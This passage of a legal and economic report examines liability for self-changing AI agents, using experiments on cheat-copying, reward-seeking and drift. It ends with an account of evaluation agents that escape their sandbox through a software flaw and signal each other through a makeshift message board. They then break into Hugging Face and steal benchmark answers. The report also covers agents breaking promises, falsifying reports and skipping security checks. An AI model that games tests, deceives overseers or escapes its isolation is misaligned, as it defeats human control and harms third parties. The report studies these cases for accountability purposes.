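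Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results show how a cheat spreads once it exists, but provide much less evidence of how often one would arise in a company's own team of agents.

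Whether these agents would legally count as self-changing depends on what the law treats as the system. Each agent had fixed weights and did not rewrite its own instructions, so a statute that applied to each agent separately would probably not cover them. A legislator could instead treat the whole team as the system and the shared record as its memory. The team would then count as self-changing, because its own past work altered what it did next.

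### Whether training pushes models in a predictable direction

Monitoring would be easier if researchers could forecast where drift leads. Some of the best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks many times, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to work out what the grader rewards. It behaves the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

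Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They then trained copies of these on thousands of invented documents about what different people and programs prefer. In one version, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones; in the other, these preferences were reversed. If the model's style changes to match the grader each time, its beliefs about the grader are guiding its behaviour.

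Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed much less between checkpoints, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, and it usually identified the right one. It did worst with a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

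They applied the same method to honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

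OpenAI's staff ran this training, so it is not an example of a system changing itself. It matters here because an AI system that trained its own successor would probably use reinforcement learning too. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests, but the evidence on the other two was mixed.

In December, vigji tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Differences in the amount or kind of training might explain this, but so far the trend has been shown only in o3, not for reinforcement learning in general.

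A theory of why traits spread could help explain when the effect appears. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is any recurring feature of a model's behaviour, such as reasoning about the grader. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

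Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model reasons about its grader in 1% of attempts, and that these attempts score slightly better than the others, so each round of training multiplies the odds of such reasoning by 1.1. The odds start at 1 to 99 and are even after about 48 rounds. After about 96 rounds, the model reasons this way in 99% of attempts. A developer who measured the multiplier early could forecast this rise while the trait was still rare, as long as the multiplier stayed the same.

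*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy mathematical model, that more varied training also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that works in only one of a hundred training environments earns rewards only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn them in all hundred. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

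Forecasts of the weights themselves are further along. Yuchen and colleagues, in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied 13 models and found that the main part of the change in weights followed a straight line during training. By extending the line from an early stage, they sped up training by as much as 2.5 times and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. This method forecasts how well a model will reason, but nobody can yet use it to predict whether the model will keep its promises.

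### Predicting a direction and predicting an act

Saying that self-changing systems drift is different from saying that the general direction of the drift can be expected, or that someone can predict a particular act. People who argue about these systems often treat the three claims as one. A car insurer, for example, knows that some of its customers will crash and that new drivers crash more often, but not which driver will crash next Tuesday.

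The experiments are strong evidence that drift occurs. Shao and colleagues found it in several kinds of agent, and Vaid produced it by changing a few words in a shared file. Both ran their tests in the lab, often with a trap or a planted way to cheat, so the rate of drift in ordinary use is still unknown.

The evidence that drift moves in an expected direction is good but patchy. Before testing for honesty, Højmark and colleagues expected the late checkpoint to respond more to its beliefs about the grader, and it did. Vaid recorded a numerical range for each hypothesis before each experiment and correctly predicted that marking a cheat as accepted would encourage copying. In these cases and in Shao's workflow experiment, behaviour moved towards whatever earned approval or a high score, at the expense of things the score left out. Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow this pattern, so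 a developer cannot assume the direction of drift in an untested model.

Someone can correctly predict the direction of a change without being able to predict its size. Beliefs about the grader changed the rate of promise-breaking by 16 percentage points in the early o3 checkpoint and by 78 in the late one. Someone who had seen only the first number might have guessed that the second would be larger, but had no basis for guessing that it would be nearly five times as large. This uncertainty matters less for legal foreseeability, which does not depend on exactly how much harm occurs or when.

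Predicting a particular act is even harder. To forecast the customer service agent's collapse at round 60, someone would have needed to know that a customer would demand an unreasonable refund, that the agent would grant it and that the customer would then give a high rating. The collapse could be explained only afterwards, from the logs. The researchers who ran the Darwin Gödel Machine came closer. They had evidently considered that agents might remove the markers, since they had forbidden it, but they could not have known which version would do it.

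A developer can predict a particular act after testing the same model in the same situation. Every gpt-5.6-luna agent that saw three accepted cheats in Vaid's record cheated, so a developer who had run that test could have predicted with near certainty that the next agent would cheat. A developer who had tested the model only on its own would have expected it to cheat about 7% of the time.

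## Why the threat of damages may not make developers careful enough

Testing an agent in the situations it will meet costs money and delays releases, but liability gives the developer a financial reason to do it anyway. A company that expects to pay for any damage its agent causes will keep spending on safety as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected claims, and no official has to tell it which tests to run. How well this works depends on the company and the kind of harm.

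### When to rely on courts and when on safety rules

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each approach costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense when the company understands the risk better than the state does. Developers of self-changing systems usually do, because they have the logs, the earlier versions and the results of failed tests, which outsiders can see only with the company's permission. But this advantage shrinks once a system has changed, because the developer may not have tested the new version either. A regulator who received incident reports from every company might also recognise a danger that each company had seen only once. *A Model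 of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) allows for such cases, in which companies and the regulator each know something the other doesn't.

The kind of liability also matters. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence it must also work out which precautions were worth taking, as a regulator must, which is difficult when the technology is new.

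Regulation has an advantage over the threat of damages whenever a system could do more damage than its developer can afford to pay for. It often has an advantage also because victims can sue only if they notice the harm and trace it to someone. If an agent has overwritten the notes that led it to skip a security check, it may be impossible to reconstruct what happened. A million customers who each lose five dollars are also unlikely to go to court.

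Liability is generally cheaper to run than regulation, because courts cost money only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect many companies that would never have hurt anyone. Approving every update to a model that learns daily would be especially expensive. But inspecting a handful of large laboratories would cost little compared with what they spend, and courts would struggle with thousands of separate claims about the same software.

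For a spam filter, these considerations mostly favour liability. The vendor knows the product, the damage is usually small and a licence would cost more than it was worth. A laboratory whose models help build their successors also knows its product, which favours liability, but the possible harm is much larger and harder to trace. Shavell similarly concludes that, in the economy in general, liability suits the risks behind typical lawsuits, while many serious hazards to health and the environment are better handled by direct regulation.

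### What a company does when it cannot pay for all the harm

Suppose a company spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident causes harm worth h. If the company must pay for all of the harm, its expected cost is x + p(x)h. This is also the expected cost to society, so the spending on care that minimizes the company's expected cost also minimizes society's.

A company with assets y, smaller than h, can lose only y. It therefore minimises x + p(x)y and takes less care than a company that could pay h in full. This is called the judgment-proof problem because a court cannot collect money that the company doesn't have.

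For example, let p(x) = 0.1e^(−x/10), with all amounts in millions of dollars. A company that spends nothing on care has a 10% chance of an accident, and each extra $10 million spent on care cuts that chance by about 63%. If the company would lose L in an accident, another dollar of care stops paying for itself when 0.01Le^(−x/10) = 1. That gives x = 10 ln(L/100), or zero if L is 100 or less. If an accident would cause $1 billion of harm, the results are as follows.

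| What the company stands to lose | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (all the harm) | 23.0 | 1% | 33.0 |
| 400 | 13.9 | 2.5% | 38.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10% | 100 |

The company with $100 million saves $23 million by taking no care, and the public bears $90 million more in expected harm. The simple formula leaves out that money spent on care is no longer available to victims. When this is included, as Shavell explains, the company minimises x + p(x)(y − x). This changes little here, since spending on care falls from $13.9 million to $13.8 million in the second case and rises from zero to about $0.9 million in the third.

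A rich company may also take too little care if its victims often fail to sue. Shavell writes q for the chance of a lawsuit after an accident, so the company minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y). If an accident would cause $1 billion of harm, a company that can pay in full but expects a lawsuit only 40% of the time stands to lose an average of $400 million per accident. It therefore takes the same care as a company that owns $400 million and always gets sued.

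A negligence rule can reduce the problem, because a company that takes the required care owes no damages. Suppose a court requires $23 million of care. If the company with $400 million takes less, its best option is to spend $13.9 million on care and expect to lose another $10 million in damages. That totals $23.9 million, so meeting the standard is slightly cheaper. The company with $100 million still spends nothing, because its expected loss without any care is only $10 million. In this example, a company needs about $368 million at stake before meeting the standard is cheaper than falling short of it.

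This result depends on the court knowing the right amount of care and being able to check what the company did. Negligence also does little to limit how much of a risky activity companies do, as Shavell shows. Once a company has spent its $23 million, it pays nothing for the 1% risk that remains, so it has no financial reason to run fewer systems or let them change less often. Under strict liability, the remaining risk would cost it an expected $10 million per system. If software becomes riskier with each change, the number of changes may matter as much as the care taken over each one.

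### The argument from AI that evolves unexpectedly

The law and economics scholar Mitja Kovač applies the judgment-proof problem to AI in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*. An AI system that learns by itself may develop in ways its designers did not intend, and the people and companies behind it may be unable to pay for any harm it causes. The threat of damages would then not make them careful enough, and victims would not receive full compensation. Kovač concludes that the state should set safety rules in advance, and suggests a specialised agency for superhuman AI, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration.

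Kovač also opposes giving AI systems legal personality. This fits the rest of the argument, since a system that owned nothing would be completely judgment-proof, and victims could sue it but would collect nothing from it.

The argument's weakest step is from unexpected change to harm that nobody can pay for. A spam filter that evolves in unintended ways may lose only a few emails, while an unchanging program that runs a chemical plant badly can bankrupt its owner. The judgment-proof problem depends on how large the harm is compared with the developer's assets. Self-change makes it worse only when it increases the possible harm or makes a lawsuit less likely because the cause is harder to trace.

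Unexpected behaviour is also a problem for regulators, who cannot write a rule against a harm nobody could have imagined. They can still require precautions that help with many kinds of failure, such as keeping logs, retesting after changes and being able to restore an earlier version. Kovač's argument supports such general rules better than it supports a detailed list of forbidden behaviours.

The argument is harder to apply to today's largest developers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so it could pay for the $1 billion accident above with about four days' profit. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, raise the same difficulty for regulation in general, noting that the judgment-proof problem applies particularly to small firms, yet governments often regulate large corporations with plenty of money and access to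 insurance.

Even a large company can be unable to pay for a large enough disaster, and no payment would undo some kinds of harm. A company's market value is also a poor measure of what victims could collect, because much of it depends on expected future profits. After a serious accident, customers might leave and the share price might collapse just as the claims arrived, making the assets y in the formula much smaller than they had looked before.

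The problem arises much sooner with small companies. A start-up with a few million dollars can let an agent built on someone else's model edit its own tools and run a client's payment system. A large company might also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little. Courts or legislators could respond with vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for harm that another causes. Shavell supports this where the party with money can influence the one that takes the risk. For example, a model's developer could refuse access to customers who let agents edit their own safety checks, but it would lose most of that control if it released the model's weights publicly.

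Pommey (2026) studies firms in which one party hires another to prevent accidents, and shows that it matters which of them the regulator penalises only when they may be unable to pay. If everyone can pay, they can settle the cost between themselves. A rule that made only the start-up liable could therefore lead to less care than one that also made the company supplying the model liable, even if both rules set the same total penalty.

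### Insurance, shared pools and extra damages

Companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause also have less reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, someone with $10,000 buys $100,000 of cover, and most of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. Legislators can make insurance compulsory, and the European Parliament recommended in 2017 that the European Commission consider doing so for robots and AI.

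The effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the law requires the company with $100 million to insure against the full $1 billion. If the insurer can see how careful the company is and sets the premium equal to the expected harm, the company will minimise x + p(x) × 1,000. It will spend $23 million on care and pay a premium of about $10 million, both of which it can afford.

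If the insurer cannot see how careful a company is, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the company takes care. A fully insured company then gains nothing from being careful, and the chance of an accident goes back up to 10%. The company with $400 million, which would have spent $13.9 million on care without insurance, spends nothing. Compulsory insurance would compensate its victims but make an accident four times as likely. This is why Shavell argues that it is sometimes better to forbid liability insurance than to require it.

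A system that changes itself is harder for an insurer to observe, because the version tested to set the premium may no longer exist a month later. The insurer could demand access to the logs and the right to test again, or refuse to cover changes outside an agreed range. Curtis Karnow proposed an early version of this idea in 1996, which Kovač discusses. Under Karnow's scheme, software agents would need a certificate backed by insurance, with higher premiums for more intelligent agents, and websites would deal only with certified ones. The scheme depends on insurers being able to tell which agents are riskier, but they have few past losses to learn from.

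Insurers may also refuse to cover very large losses at any price. The US nuclear industry handles such losses through a shared pool. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The law also caps their total liability, so victims or taxpayers would bear any further loss unless Congress found another source of money.

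A pool makes it more likely that victims get paid, but it can weaken each member's reason to be careful. If ten AI developers split every loss equally, a developer that caused a $1 billion accident would pay only $100 million. In the example above, a company that stands to lose $100 million spends nothing on care. To keep each other careful, members would need to inspect one another or charge the riskier ones more, but rival laboratories may resist inspections that could reveal their methods.

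A tax on expected harm avoids part of the problem, because a company that could not pay for a disaster may still be able to pay a tax on a small risk of one. Shavell describes a firm with $100,000 whose pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm could not pay the damages in full but could easily pay a $10,000 tax. To set such a tax on AI, the state would have to estimate the chance of an accident in advance and keep revising the estimate as the system changed.

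Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed using punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the harm in the case, to cover uninsurable risks. No court could make a company pay for a disaster that destroyed the company or the courts. Weil would therefore have courts charge the company for that risk earlier, when its system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. Courts could award these damages even if the company had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

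Weil's proposal extends an ordinary argument about punitive damages. Shavell considers them harmful in general, because they can make companies too cautious, but makes an exception when companies sometimes escape liability. If a company pays for only a fraction q of the harm it causes, multiplying damages by 1/q restores its incentive to be careful. A company that causes an uninsurable disaster is sure to escape most of its liability, so Weil would collect the missing money through punitive damages in smaller cases.

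To make a company pay for the risk of a disaster, a court may have to award enormous damages for a smaller accident. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million, and a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $10 million of damage. If the court could charge for the risk only when the smaller accident happened, it would have to add $10 billion to the damages. If the court put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 instead, it would have to add $100 billion.

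Few experts could confidently choose between those two estimates, and a jury would find it harder. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, although it has sometimes compared the award with the harm that could have occurred. A start-up could not pay $10 billion, so the proposal works best for companies that are very rich but not rich enough to pay for a catastrophe. The proposal also requires smaller accidents to happen first. A fault that stays hidden until it causes a disaster would never lead to a punitive award, though a developer that feared such awards might look harder for faults.

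### Using safety rules and liability together

A legislature can adopt any of these remedies without giving up liability. Shavell shows why combining safety rules with liability often works better than using either alone. In his model, companies differ in how much harm they could cause. Each company knows its own potential for harm, but the regulator knows only how that potential is distributed across the industry, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits a company of average risk, which makes it too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones.

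Liability can make dangerous developers take more care than the standard requires. The regulator can then lower the standard, because it no longer has to restrain those developers. Suppose, using the same accident formula, that half of all developers could cause $200 million of harm and the other half $1.8 billion. All of them could pay, but victims sue only half the time.

A single standard would require every developer to spend $23 million on care, and the average total cost, counting care and expected harm, would be $33.0 million per developer. With liability alone, the safer developers would spend nothing on care and the more dangerous ones would spend $22.0 million, and the average total cost would be $31.0 million. If the regulator also required everyone to spend at least $6.9 million, the safer developers would take the right amount of care and the others would still choose to spend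 $22.0 million. The average total cost would fall to $29.5 million.

Combining liability with a safety standard doesn't always help. In Shavell's model, liability alone gives the best result when companies can pay for all the harm they cause and are always sued for it. A rich laboratory whose accidents can be traced to it may be close to this case. Liability adds nothing to a standard when companies have very little to lose, and a start-up with no money is close to that case.

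*On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) shows that differences in wealth are enough to justify using both tools, even without persistent errors in enforcement. The table above suggests why. Companies that can pay for a $1 billion accident already choose $23 million of care, so a minimum standard mainly affects those that would otherwise spend little or nothing. This reasoning applies well to the AI industry, because companies of very different sizes can use similar models.

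*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) reaches a similar result without assuming that companies go bankrupt or escape lawsuits. In its model, companies are liable for negligence but don't know how much care a court will later demand. When they are only slightly unsure, they tend to take too much care, because a little extra greatly reduces their chance of losing a case. When they are very unsure, they may take too little, because the same extra care hardly changes that chance.

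Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then new, as an example of great uncertainty. Developers of self-changing AI face similar uncertainty today, since courts have had little opportunity to decide what reasonable care means for an agent that rewrites its own tools. A minimum standard helps because companies then know that courts will not accept less. Kolstad and colleagues find that the regulator should usually set this minimum below the ideal level of care, because fear of liability leads companies to exceed the minimum. But if companies are already too cautious, even a low minimum makes things worse. The finding also assumes that a company can meet the standard and still lose a negligence case.

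Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that it is sometimes better to protect companies that comply. They consider activities that benefit the public more than the companies behind them, such as research that other firms can copy. They assume that the state cannot subsidise these activities and that courts sometimes wrongly blame a safe company for not taking extra precautions. A safe company may then abandon a useful project for fear of damages it should not have to pay.

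Suppose a self-changing system is worth $15 million to society, of which the developer would keep $1.5 million. It has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and no further precaution would reduce that chance. The expected harm is $10 million, so society would gain a net $5 million. But if courts would wrongly hold the developer liable after 20% of such accidents, its expected damages are $2 million, which is more than the $1.5 million it would keep, so it will not build the system.

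A regulator could prevent this loss by judging the design safe in advance and limiting the developer's liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that this can help even if the regulator makes mistakes too. They recommend full protection from lawsuits only where the activity would benefit society even if an unsafe company took no precautions. Otherwise, companies that comply should still face lawsuits, but for smaller damages. They suggest that full protection might make sense for vaccines and other medicines but not for aircraft.

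An AI tool that suggests translations might qualify for full protection from liability. Protecting a system that helps build more capable successors would be much harder to justify, because a single unsafe one might do more harm than many safe ones did good. Any protection would have to end once a system changed in a way the regulator had not assessed. Otherwise, a developer could get approval for a harmless first version and owe no damages for harm caused by later ones.

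## How liability works when nobody foresaw what the system would do

The fear of paying damages makes a developer careful only if victims can win in court. When a system has changed since its release, the developer can answer any claim by arguing that the system was safe at first and nobody could have known it would become unsafe. The strength of this defense depends on what the victim has to prove.

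### What a claimant must show

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The claimant must also show that the breach caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Suppose a clinic maintains its website with the coding agent described earlier, which saved a note about skipping a security check, and thieves get in through unchecked code and publish patients' records.

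American courts sometimes judge breach using a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under the formula, a reasonable person takes a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. If reading the agent's notes costs $10,000 a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million theft, a reasonable developer reads them, because the expected saving is $50,000 a year.

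When an agent changes itself after release, a developer that tested it thoroughly beforehand may have done nothing wrong up to that point. To prove a breach, the patients would then need to show that the developer later failed to read the notes, test again or respond to an alert. If the agent runs on the clinic's own computers, where the developer cannot see it, the clinic may be the careless party.

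Causation can be harder to prove than breach. The patients must show that proper care would probably have prevented the theft. Suppose the developer should have retested the agent every month and didn't. The patients can win if a retest would have caught the problem 90% of the time, but they normally lose if it would have caught it only 40% of the time, because the theft would probably have happened anyway. A developer whose best test catches 40% of faults could therefore skip it every time and never pay damages, even though the test would have prevented 40% of the thefts.

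Under product liability law, claimants do not always have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Many courts follow the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, under which the test is the product's condition when the company sold or distributed it. That condition would not include a harmful behaviour that an AI agent learned six months later.

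The patients could answer that the design was defective from the start, because the agent could learn to skip security checks and nothing stopped it. Under the restatement, they would have to point to a reasonable alternative design, such as an agent that needs a person's approval before it saves a note about security, which makes the argument much like one about negligence. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, but that was an early ruling in one case.

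### Two arguments that nobody is responsible

Curtis Karnow based his insurance scheme for software agents on a broader argument about causation. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), Karnow, then a practising lawyer, imagined an air traffic control system made up of many interacting programs that change as they work. Every accident has countless causes, and courts use foreseeability to pick out those for which someone should pay. Karnow argued that this method does not work for such systems because, although everyone knows they will sometimes fail, no one can foresee a particular failure or trace it to one program. A court would then have to leave the victim with nothing or choose a culprit more or less arbitrarily. Karnow's insurance fund would avoid that choice by paying victims regardless of who had caused the harm.

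In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued more generally that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. That requires them to know how it will behave and to be able to choose otherwise. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns in use can predict its later behaviour, even in principle, so neither has the necessary control and holding them responsible would be unjust. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

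The weak step in Matthias's argument is the one from unpredictable behaviour to lack of control. A developer may be unable to predict what a system will learn, but it controls whether to release the system, what the system can reach and how closely anyone watches it. The law makes people who keep tigers pay for the injuries the animals cause, even though they can't predict whom a tiger will bite. Employers likewise pay for many wrongs that their employees commit at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. Matthias's argument is stronger against moral blame, or against criminal liability that requires knowledge or intent, than against a duty to pay compensation.

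Karnow's point about many interacting programs is harder to answer. If ten companies' agents negotiate with one another and together crash a market, each company might show that its agent worked properly in every test. A court applying strict liability still wouldn't know which of the ten should pay, or how to divide the damages.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

To decide whether harm was foreseeable, courts usually consider only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. The classic British case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him badly. The boy won because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, even though nobody could have foreseen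 the explosion.

The Privy Council had decided the *Wagon Mound* case two years earlier. A ship's crew had spilled oil in Sydney Harbour, welders' sparks set it alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. The trial judge found that a reasonable person could not have known the oil would burn on water. The Privy Council therefore held that the company operating the ship was not liable in negligence for the fire, even though the spill had also foreseeably fouled the wharf.

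Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. "An AI agent hurts somebody" is always foreseeable, but the description becomes less so as it includes more of the steps the agent took, and a full account almost never is. For the clinic, a sensible description might be that an agent rewarded for finishing jobs quickly learned to neglect security. Experiments such as those of Shao and Vaid would help the patients, because they are published evidence that agents tend to sacrifice whatever their scores leave out. As such evidence builds up, developers can call fewer kinds of failure unforeseeable. Refusing to read it would not protect them, since the test is what a reasonable developer should have known.

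A gap remains for harms of a new kind, like the burning oil. It is narrower than the one Matthias described, because an unpredictable act can still cause a familiar kind of harm.

### How the new EU directive treats learning after sale

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets individuals claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones.

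A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes, which is close to a direct rejection of Matthias's conclusion.

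The directive also changes the date as of which a court judges a product's safety. This is usually the date the product goes on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, it is the date that control ends. A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else, or if it authorises another company's changes. It then cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after sale, if the cause was its software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A vendor that runs its agent on its own servers would therefore remain answerable for how the agent changes after sale.

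A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. For example, a firm might retrain a general office agent to give medical advice. According to the preamble, continuous learning can itself be a substantial modification. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period after which the right to compensation normally expires. The EU's AI Act also uses the term in its rules on when a system needs a new assessment.

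Manufacturers keep one defence that could matter a great deal for self-changing systems. They are not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the older version of this defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the particular company knew.

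A German case from 1995 suggests how the defence might apply to agents that drift. A bottle of mineral water exploded and injured a child. Bottlers knew that some reusable bottles had fine cracks, but no inspection could reliably find them all. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence because it covers only dangers that nobody could know about. This danger was well known, even though nobody could tell which bottle would burst. A developer that knows its agents sometimes drift, but not which agent will or when, is in much the same position as the bottler. Courts applying the new directive may not follow this reasoning, and national governments can also remove the defence for certain products.

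A court can also order a manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption.

These rules do little for businesses, because only natural persons can claim and the directive does not cover property or data used exclusively for professional purposes. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help both people and companies prove negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. A European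 company harmed by someone else's agent must therefore rely mainly on its contracts and on national negligence law.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

California took a much more direct approach with AB 316, a law in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

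The law still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. In the clinic case, the developer could not use the agent's own decision to skip the check as a defence, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected this or that the clinic had ignored a warning.

AB 316 may change the outcome of fewer cases than its wording suggests. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot owe damages, so courts already had little reason to accept the defence the law forbids, that the machine alone was to blame. The law mainly saves claimants from having to argue the point. A developer can also rephrase the forbidden defence as a permitted one, by arguing that the system was so autonomous that its conduct was unforeseeable. Judges will have to separate the two defences, which they can do by asking what kind of harm the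 developer should have expected.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented test of these ideas began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. The company had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off filters it uses in public products, to measure their full ability.

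The test environment had no direct internet access, and the agents could install software packages only through an internal server running Artifactory. They found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get out, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its production database.

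Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as driven "end to end" by an autonomous system of AI agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report of August 26, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents also reached five customer datasets, although Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or datasets.

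As with Vaid's teams, whether the agents were a self-changing system depends on whether the law treats each agent as a separate system or the whole group as one. OpenAI has not said that any agent updated its own weights during the attack, but the agents had together turned Artifactory into an improvised message board.

OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and some earned rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke in, copied the original and received full credit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also stole answers instead of working them out, but on a larger scale.

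A negligence claim over the attack would have strong evidence of breach. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found agents accessing the internet without permission. Staff traced a June 27 monitoring alert to the message board but decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. A court would try to set hindsight aside and ask what reasonable staff would have done in June. The unauthorised internet access and the message board together suggested that the isolation around models built to attack computers was failing, even if the message board alone might have seemed merely odd.

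Another dispute is over who noticed the attack first. OpenAI wrote on July 21 that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity, and that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two teams made contact. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead describes OpenAI's position as being that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint's version would be stronger evidence that OpenAI was not watching its tests closely enough.

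Causation looks easier to prove here than in the clinic example, because there are logs and stopping the tests would probably have prevented the attack. The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle, because Californian courts often refuse to award negligence damages for financial harm without injury or property damage. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. A company whose main cost was investigating a break-in might face the same objection.

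Product liability law is a poor fit for the attack. The main driver was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no sale at which to judge whether it was defective. The new EU directive would be little help for the same reason, even setting aside its date and its exclusion of business claimants. Product liability laws can miss harm that a laboratory's models cause before anyone buys them.

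### Why California calls the attack foreseeable

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the community shares, and breaches of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It did not sue for negligence.

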